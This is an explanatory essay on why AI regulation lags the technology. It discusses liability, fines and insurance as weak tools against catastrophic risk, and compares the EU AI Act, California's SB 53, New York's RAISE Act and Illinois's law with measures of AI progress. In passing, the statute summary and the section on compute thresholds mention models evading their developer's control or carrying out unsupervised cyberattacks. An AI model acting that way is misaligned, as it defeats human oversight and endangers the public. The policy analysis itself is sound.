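# Why AI Regulation Lags Behind the Technology, and Why Fines and Insurance Fall Short Against Catastrophic Risk

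## Rules, fines, liability and insurance as ways to control risk

Governments can control an activity that might hurt people in two broad ways. They can set conditions that a company must meet before it goes ahead, or they can let it go ahead and make it pay if something goes wrong. Both are harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures and agencies usually take years to write and start enforcing binding rules for a new technology, a delay called regulatory lag or the pacing problem, while AI models change within months. Making companies pay afterwards doesn't require officials to know in advance how to build a safe model, but a company can pay only what it has, and some of the harms that people fear from AI are larger than any company's assets.

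### Why a company may take too little care

A company that sells something risky keeps the profit, while the harm may fall on strangers. Economists call such harm an externality, and a company that looks only at its own accounts has no reason to spend money preventing it. In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) writes that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on third parties who had no choice.

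Much of the theory in this field comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a small example in which an accident costs its victims 100 and the injurer can choose how careful to be:

| Care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
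| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The expected loss from an accident is the harm multiplied by its chance. Suppose this loss is 15 when an injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5, so the total cost to society falls to 13. High care costs another 3 but reduces the expected loss by only 2 more, so the total rises to 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents. In symbols, if *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm, society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*. An injurer who never has to pay for the harm minimises *x* alone, so they spend nothing on care and society bears a cost of 15.

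One invented example will serve from here on. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected loss would then fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precaution is worth $500 million a year to society, which is $200 million more than it costs. Society wants the developer to buy it. A developer that would pay for none of the catastrophe is $300 million a year better off without it. (Nobody knows real probabilities of this kind with anything like such precision, and a good deal turns on that.)

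### Four tools

Preventive regulation applies before any harm occurs. A regulator requires tests, a licence or a particular safeguard, and can stop a developer that has not complied. In the example, it would order the precaution. To do that well, the regulator has to know that the precaution exists, what it costs and how much risk it removes. The developer's ability to pay $100 billion matters much less, because the purpose is to prevent the harm that would make the payment necessary.

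A fine is a payment to the state after a breach or a harm. If it punishes harm, officials need to establish how much harm occurred and who caused it. If it punishes the breach of a rule, they need to detect the breach, and somebody must already have written a rule worth obeying, which brings back the knowledge problem of preventive regulation. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses the second kind of fine. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers. The violations are failing to publish or send required documents, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and departing from one's own published safety framework. Only the state's Attorney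 General can sue for the penalty.

That ceiling applies to penalties for breaching the listed duties, not for causing deaths. A separate clause preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so victims can still bring any lawsuit they could have brought before. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the act more broadly than its wording supports, as limiting penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

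Those lawsuits fall under liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two basic rules. Strict liability makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, while negligence makes them pay only if they took less care than the courts consider proper. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

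Under strict liability, a court needs to know the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care would have been right and how much the injurer took. Suppose the developer in the example is strictly liable and able to pay. Without the precaution, it faces expected damages of $1 billion a year. With it, the developer faces $800 million, made up of $300 million for the precaution and $500 million in expected damages. It therefore buys the precaution, even if no official knows about it. The developer must, however, understand its own risk and what would reduce it. Although it pays damages only after the harm, expecting to pay them gives it a reason to take precautions beforehand.

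Negligence can produce the same precaution if the courts set the standard correctly, but it is poor at controlling how much of the risky activity goes on. A developer that has taken due care owes nothing for the remaining 0.5% chance, so it doesn't count that $500 million of yearly expected loss when deciding whether to run the project at all. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. This makes negligence harder to apply to the AI industry, which consists largely of research and development.

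Insurance lets a developer exchange a small chance of an enormous bill for a regular premium. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and charges accordingly, the developer still has an incentive to take care. A fair premium for the whole $100 billion would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer spends $300 million to save $500 million. If the insurer cannot see the difference, the premium is the same either way and the developer skips the precaution. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell notes that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

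An insurer has to know nearly everything a regulator would have to know: the size of the risk, the effect of the precaution, and whether the customer has really adopted it. Insurance moves this knowledge problem to a private company with its own money at stake, which may be an improvement but doesn't solve the problem. Some companies also have little reason to buy insurance. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums can bring such a company's expected losses forward and spread them over time, but that the company has no reason of its own to insure against a debt it could never be made to pay. The law would have to require it to buy insurance.

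### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 supplies a legal definition of catastrophic risk. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things in that incident:

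- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

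This is a sensible trigger for reporting duties, but it covers harms that courts could remedy to very different degrees. Large companies can pay for an accident that injures 60 people, or for $2 billion of damage. Such harms are catastrophic under the statute, but liability can still work normally for them. The point at which a company can no longer pay depends partly on which company caused the harm, since a loss that ruins a start-up may only reduce a technology giant's profits for the year.

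Other harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a magazine essay in favour of holding developers liable, describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, though the courts would still be open and the victims could divide what was left. The essay distinguishes this case from human extinction, after which nobody remains to sue, and from a disaster so disruptive that the legal system stops working. In those two cases, nobody could collect damages, however wealthy the developer was. The hypothetical $100 billion catastrophe is a hundred times the SB 53 property threshold, but the courts would still function after it.

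### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the standard comparison of lawsuits with safety rules, Shavell (1983) names four considerations: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell thought that societies had on the whole chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

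Companies normally know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company uses what it knows about its own risk to decide how much care to take. Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could in principle learn how dangerous each one is. Changes in risk over time are harder to handle, because a standard that suits this year's models may be wrong for next year's, and the developer will learn of the change before the regulator does.

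That advantage holds only if developers understand their risks. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not. If the companies underestimate the danger, they take too little care under liability, and a compulsory standard can correct this. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, accepts that society must rely heavily on frontier developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models, but regards liability alone as inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. This seems right, but it assumes that the outside experts can keep up.

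When the harm is extreme, limited ability to pay is a strong reason to prefer preventive rules, because a company whose assets are smaller than the harm considers only what it can lose. A rule that requires the precaution in advance does not depend on the developer having $100 billion. The rule must still be enforced, though, and fines can fail because the company lacks the money to pay them. Shavell (2005) observes in *Liability for Accidents* that regulators may need criminal penalties in such cases.

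Liability also deters less when the injurer may escape suit. Shavell had in mind pollution and slow diseases, where the harm is hard to trace or spreads thinly over many people. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly point out that if an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim may never learn that AI played any part. Weil, who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes that some chains of causation are too long for a lawsuit, and that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. In Shavell's model the injurer minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of harm, *q* the probability of suit, *h* the size of the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. If no court would survive a catastrophe, *q* is zero, so liability does nothing to deter even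 a rich developer from causing it.

The rarity of catastrophes helps the case for liability only on administrative cost, because courts incur most of their costs when harm happens, while inspectors are paid every year. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the US National Academies, judges lawsuits the better tool for very improbable events. This advantage matters less when the improbable event is enormous. In the running example, society could spend up to $200 million a year on a regulator that got the developer to take the precaution and still be no worse off. Lawsuits also cost a lot to administer. By several estimates that Shavell cites, the system uses up a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

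Abelkop (2014), in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, argues that rules and lawsuits complement each other, citing American toxic waste law, in which one statute governs how companies handle and dispose of the waste and another makes the responsible parties liable for harm afterwards. Shavell's model mostly supports the combination. Where liability still deters to some extent, the regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But in the model, liability adds nothing to regulation when injurers' assets or the odds of a suit are low enough.

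Extreme AI harms look likely to fall in or near that region, so they call for regulation, the tool that fast-changing technology makes hardest to use. An essay in Lawfare lists the judgment-proof problem, the pacing problem and the race between developers among the main reasons frontier developers underinvest in safety. In Shavell's model, the regulator has imperfect information but sets its standard immediately. A real regulator may need years, and until it finishes, the developer faces only whatever deterrence liability still provides.

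## Where the time goes when governments regulate AI

Regulatory lag is the sum of several shorter delays. Officials must notice a problem and decide to act. They draft a rule and negotiate it with the people it would affect. Engineers write technical standards that turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can test, and the government sets up an agency or expands an old one. Regulators can enforce the rule only after these steps. Governments sometimes skip a stage or run two at once, but each stage is slowed by different things, so a reform that speeds up drafting doesn't fix a shortage of inspectors.

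### How long safety rules take in other fields

The best measurements of how long regulation takes come from workplace safety in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding, about 19 years. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. About 39 of those months fell between the published proposal and the final rule, which leaves about 54 before the proposal.

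Even 93 months understates the delay. GAO counted from when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, so the figure leaves out the time OSHA took to notice the hazard. It also leaves out rules that were still unfinished, such as the standard for silica dust, which scars the lungs. OSHA staff had been working on that standard since 1997, and the agency didn't issue it until 2016. But OSHA is slow even for an American agency. Claims Journal's *Critics Say OSHA Takes Too Long on Safety Rules* (2012), a news report on the audit, says OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. That would put the EPA at roughly five years and the Transportation Department at under four.

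Governments can know about a danger for years without regulating it. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that OSHA regulate combustible dust. Two years later an explosion of sugar dust at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. Nearly six years after the recommendation, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that there was still no rule and that workers were still dying in such explosions. Part of the reason is turnover. OSHA officials told GAO that the political appointees who run the agency typically stay about three years and tend to change its priorities, so a standard that takes eight years has to remain a priority through two or three changes of leadership.

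Once OSHA has decided to act, it spends much of its time gathering evidence. The Supreme Court has held that a standard must be both technically and economically feasible, and other courts have required OSHA to show this for each industry. Staff therefore visit workplaces, but generally only those whose employers agree. Designing a survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. The budget office also reviews the draft rule, and Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* quotes an estimate by Randy Rabinowitz of the watchdog group OMB Watch that this takes from a few months to a few years. A handful of companies hold most of the evidence about AI, so an AI regulator would have the same trouble with access unless the law let it demand what it needed.

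OSHA has tried going faster. Its quickest standard, which took 15 months, set or lowered exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck down the entire standard in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. In the late 1990s, the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, to a rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, but other standards stalled for lack of staff, and Congress then cancelled the rule. GAO lists only these two standards as wholly invalidated. They explain why officials learned to be careful, although two cases don't prove that haste causes failure, and the second rule was cancelled more because of politics than bad evidence.

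Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some ordinary procedures, so the faster pace can't be attributed to deadlines alone.

### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the early stages of regulation are so hard. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, people have built their jobs, investments and other technologies around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the motor car. An early British royal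 commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The real problems became visible only after whole cities had come to depend on cars.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. His book advises assuming that some decisions will turn out wrong, and so preferring choices whose mistakes are easy to detect and reverse.

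The dilemma applies unevenly to AI. Developers can test a model for some dangers before release, such as whether it helps with making a biological weapon, so a government doesn't have to wait for harm to learn about the risk. But these tests catch only the dangers somebody thought to look for. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, point out that a system's risk depends on its use, so a customer-service chatbot becomes riskier when people ask it for mental health advice. They also note that many regulators lack the expertise to audit these models. The later half of the dilemma can be worse for AI than it was for cars, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

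Collingridge's argument explains why governments are slow to notice a problem and decide what to do, but not why they still need years after deciding. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, addressed that delay in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a volume he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert that did much to popularize the term "pacing problem". Besides the speed of the technology, Marchant attributes the gap to legal frameworks designed as if the world were static, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that are becoming slower to adjust.

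GAO's audit supports the point about static law. In the early 1970s OSHA adopted about 200 standards that industry bodies had written, and hundreds of its requirements were still based on them in 2012. The vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery, and the statute does not require OSHA to update them.

The evidence that institutions are slowing down is weaker. OSHA took an average of 70 months to issue a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO saw no clear trend. The number of standards OSHA issued did fall, from 24 in the 1980s and 23 in the 1990s to 10 in the 2000s. This is only one agency, but if regulation lags further behind AI than behind workplace hazards, the main reason is probably that AI changes faster.

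### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by law, and nearly every stage of the process has been public.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The European Commission publishes a white paper and invites comments |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
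| June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products begin (originally August 2, 2027) |

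The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and mostly left the rest alone. A general-purpose model, which can write a poem or debug a program, has no single intended use, and the proposal had no rules for such models as a class. The proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT, so Currie and colleagues are wrong to write that the release of generative AI spurred the Act. Their other statement, that ChatGPT pushed negotiators to deal with these models, is more accurate.

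The omission was only partly bad luck, because OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, ten months before the Commission published its proposal. Its importance was not yet obvious to the people drafting the law, as Collingridge would have predicted. National governments had begun adding language on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament wrote specific duties for "foundation models" into its 2023 position. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for these models in the last weeks of negotiations. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), 44 months after ChatGPT came out.

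The high-risk duties have taken longer, although they were in the proposal from the start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the new dates from the final text as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products. According to the regulation's opening paragraphs, the dates moved because the technical standards weren't ready and national governments were behind in setting up the authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance. In May 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

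Lawmakers disagreed about how to handle the delay. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the duties to begin only after it had confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than six or 12 months after that decision. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates seem the better choice, because under the Commission's plan a slow standards committee could have delayed the law. The drawback is that the duties may take effect before the standards are ready, and companies will then ask for another postponement.

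Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so delaying the start by 16 months also exempts the systems released in that time.

The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. It postponed the duties and also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, a use that had spread since lawmakers adopted the original Act. EU institutions can evidently legislate within a year when a deadline is close and the change is narrow.

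From the white paper to the start of the stand-alone high-risk duties, the AI Act will have taken about 93 months. The match with OSHA's average is a coincidence, and the two figures have different endpoints, since GAO stopped counting when OSHA published the final rule. Preparing the AI Act proposal took about 14 months and bargaining took 39. Getting ready to apply these duties will have taken another 40, counted from the Act's entry into force to the day they apply. Standards bodies and missing authorities account for at least as much of the wait as the legislature, though critics of slow regulation usually have legislatures in mind.

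### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster, partly by requiring less. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first bill on the most capable models, in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, published by the technology industry association CCIA, says Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and didn't track risk properly. He also wrote in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

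Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice, and they reported in June 2025. In July, Wiener added transparency duties for frontier developers to a narrower bill, SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The AI Act took 39 months just to get from proposal to entry into force.

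SB 53 took effect sooner because it skips the two stages that delayed the EU's high-risk duties. It makes large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so California didn't have to wait for a standards committee, and it gave the work to existing state offices. The drawback is that developers, not the state, decide what their frameworks require.

New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that legislators amend it. Gluck (2026) found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026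 and it became law in March. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with even less argument. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 and its Senate nearly so, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law closely mirrors California's, with one large addition, which is that outside auditors must examine the biggest developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the requirements for audits and safety frameworks don't apply until January 1, 2028.

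Copying another state's text evidently saves a lot of bargaining, but companies and auditors still need time to prepare for a duty nobody has had before, and Illinois allowed 18 months for that. The states' lead may also be fragile. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a set that appears deliberately coordinated, but it also covers the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. If those efforts succeed, the United States would be back to deciding whether to act.

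### How far AI moves in the meantime

The research nonprofit METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

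METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

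METR's original 2025 estimates put the time horizon of GPT-3, the leading model when the Commission proposed the AI Act, at about nine seconds. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly before the Act entered into force, was about 18 minutes. The time horizon thus rose 120-fold during the 39 months of bargaining. It has risen about another 130-fold in the 27 months since, from 18 minutes to a 40-hour week. These ratios are rough because METR has changed its set of tasks over that time.

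Researchers disagree about how rough METR's estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too, but the public data aren't sufficient to test this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the growth around 2023 and 2024 was easier than it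 looks on the chart. The doubling time matters more than the exact horizon for comparing AI with legislation, and it is also the more robust of the two.

Costs have changed at a similar speed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold each year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, the cost falls about 2,200-fold over three years (13 × 13 × 13). The fall is fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A rough calculation from those two rates gives a similar three-year fall of about 1,600-fold.

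The table shows what both trends would imply over some of the legislative spans above, if they continued.

| Span | Months | Growth in task length | Fall in cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to force | 8 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| Illinois, signature to audit duties | 18 | 32-fold | 47-fold |
| California, SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in effect | 23 | 84-fold | 140-fold |
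| AI Act, proposal to force | 39 | 1,800-fold | 4,200-fold |

The bottom row is not a forecast, because task length grew more slowly than this during the AI Act's negotiations and exponential trends end. A model that can work 84 times longer is also not 84 times as dangerous. But at that rate, task length would double twice even in the eight months of the Omnibus, which is about as fast as the EU legislates.

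Epoch's figure measures the cost of using AI, not of training it. An ability that only well-funded customers could afford when a bill was being drafted may cost almost nothing by the time the law applies. Training a frontier model is still very expensive, so the falling price of use doesn't enable thousands of companies to build one. The falling price matters more for misuse by customers than for accidents at the developer.

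Progress also makes the first stage of regulation harder. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that someone has to do a task to find out how long it takes a person, so timing a month-long task takes a month. By then, the model being tested may have a successor.

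### How computing thresholds age

Numbers in statutes go out of date much faster than general rules, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and laws on frontier AI depend heavily on one number, the amount of computation used to train a model. AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* explains that California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the arithmetic steps of the training run. New York's and Illinois's laws have the same scope. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

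Legislators like computation thresholds because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, there is little room for argument about it, and small companies are spared. But the relation between computation and capability keeps changing.

One problem with the EU's compute threshold is that it covers too many models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so when negotiators agreed on the threshold that December, it covered only the most capable models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Companies had bought more chips, and many models that were no longer among the most capable now exceeded the threshold.

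The threshold can also become too high over time, which is more worrying for safety. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, if the threshold is *C*, then *t* months after it was chosen, a model as capable as the weakest one it was meant to catch needs only about *C* × 2^(−*t*/8).

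California's legislators took their threshold of 10²⁶ operations unchanged from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Three years after that order, the formula gives 10²⁶ × 2^(−4.5), or about 4 × 10²⁴, as the number of operations needed to match a model trained at the threshold. With the 14-month halving time it would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, and with the five-month one less than 10²⁴. On the central estimate, a developer could by now match such a model with less than half the computation that triggers the EU's stricter presumption.

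The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a real case in January 2025 with its R1 model. On mathematics and coding tests, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available. DeepSeek reported that the base model underneath R1 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that turned the base model into R1 added comparatively little.

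Training thresholds such as 10²⁶ also leave out computation used after training, even though a developer can get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer on each question. This way of improving a system becomes more attractive as running models gets cheaper.

A fixed threshold is still useful. The first company to reach a new capability will usually spend heavily on computation, so the law will usually cover it. It misses developers who reach the same capability a year or two later at a fraction of the cost. A fixed number may therefore remain adequate for quite a while if the fear is that the world's most advanced model escapes its developer's control, but it becomes outdated much sooner if the fear is that somebody uses a cheap model to help make a weapon.

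Lawmakers anticipated this problem. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them, so any change must again be drafted and negotiated.

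## Whether slow regulation is a fault

Regulatory lag is a fault only if an earlier rule would have done more good than harm, and there are serious reasons to doubt that. Existing law may already cover much of what AI does. Legislatures may be slow because they have decided not to act, in which case faster procedures wouldn't help. And a government that waits may learn enough to write a better rule.

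### How much existing law already covers

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses retells the story and accepts its moral that old law often deals with new machines without trouble.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the fullest case that this holds for AI. Defamation law punishes people for carelessly publishing a damaging falsehood, whoever or whatever composed it, so a company can be liable for what its chatbot makes up about a mayor. Courts have applied negligence law to both haystacks and passenger elevators. Judges were already applying general law to elevators when legislatures passed many special rules, some of them silly. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed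 elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds consumer protection and product recall to the list. It also counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. That number doesn't show much, since standards and guidance documents may not be binding, but the essay is right that existing law already applies to AI. For example, a regulator can pursue a company that lies about its AI product without a new statute, because such lies are already illegal.

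Bennett Moses doesn't think the churn story settles the matter, though, and describes four kinds of legal problem that new technology still causes:

- Nobody may know how an old rule applies. When in vitro fertilisation arrived, one woman could supply the egg and another give birth, so a rule about a child's "mother" became ambiguous.
- A rule may cover too much or too little. American disability law protected people with an existing impairment, but probably not people whose genetic tests predicted one.
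- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.
- Society may need a rule that it never had reason to write before.

New rules are needed most for catastrophic risk. Negligence law doesn't require a developer to test before release whether a model can help someone make biological weapons; a court only decides afterwards whether skipping the test was careless. Recall powers also come too late once a model's weights are public.

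The elevator story is weaker support for Dickinson than it looks. Some of the special elevator laws required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem like sensible requirements. Elevators also hurt a few people at a time, so judges could work out the proper standard of care over many cases. One treatise on elevator law needed a second edition within nine years. Courts can't learn that way from accidents so harmful that even one would be unacceptable. Dickinson also concedes that victims may struggle to prove fault when nobody can explain an AI system's behavior, although courts have ways of easing that burden.

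So existing law leaves a fairly small gap for defamation, fraud and defective cars, and a much larger one for catastrophes.

### Delay as a political choice

Disagreement, rather than the time it takes to write a bill, is holding up AI legislation in Congress. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that dozens more were before both chambers by September 2026. That month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

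Companies spend heavily to influence AI regulation. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

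They also spend on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and lost his primary in June.

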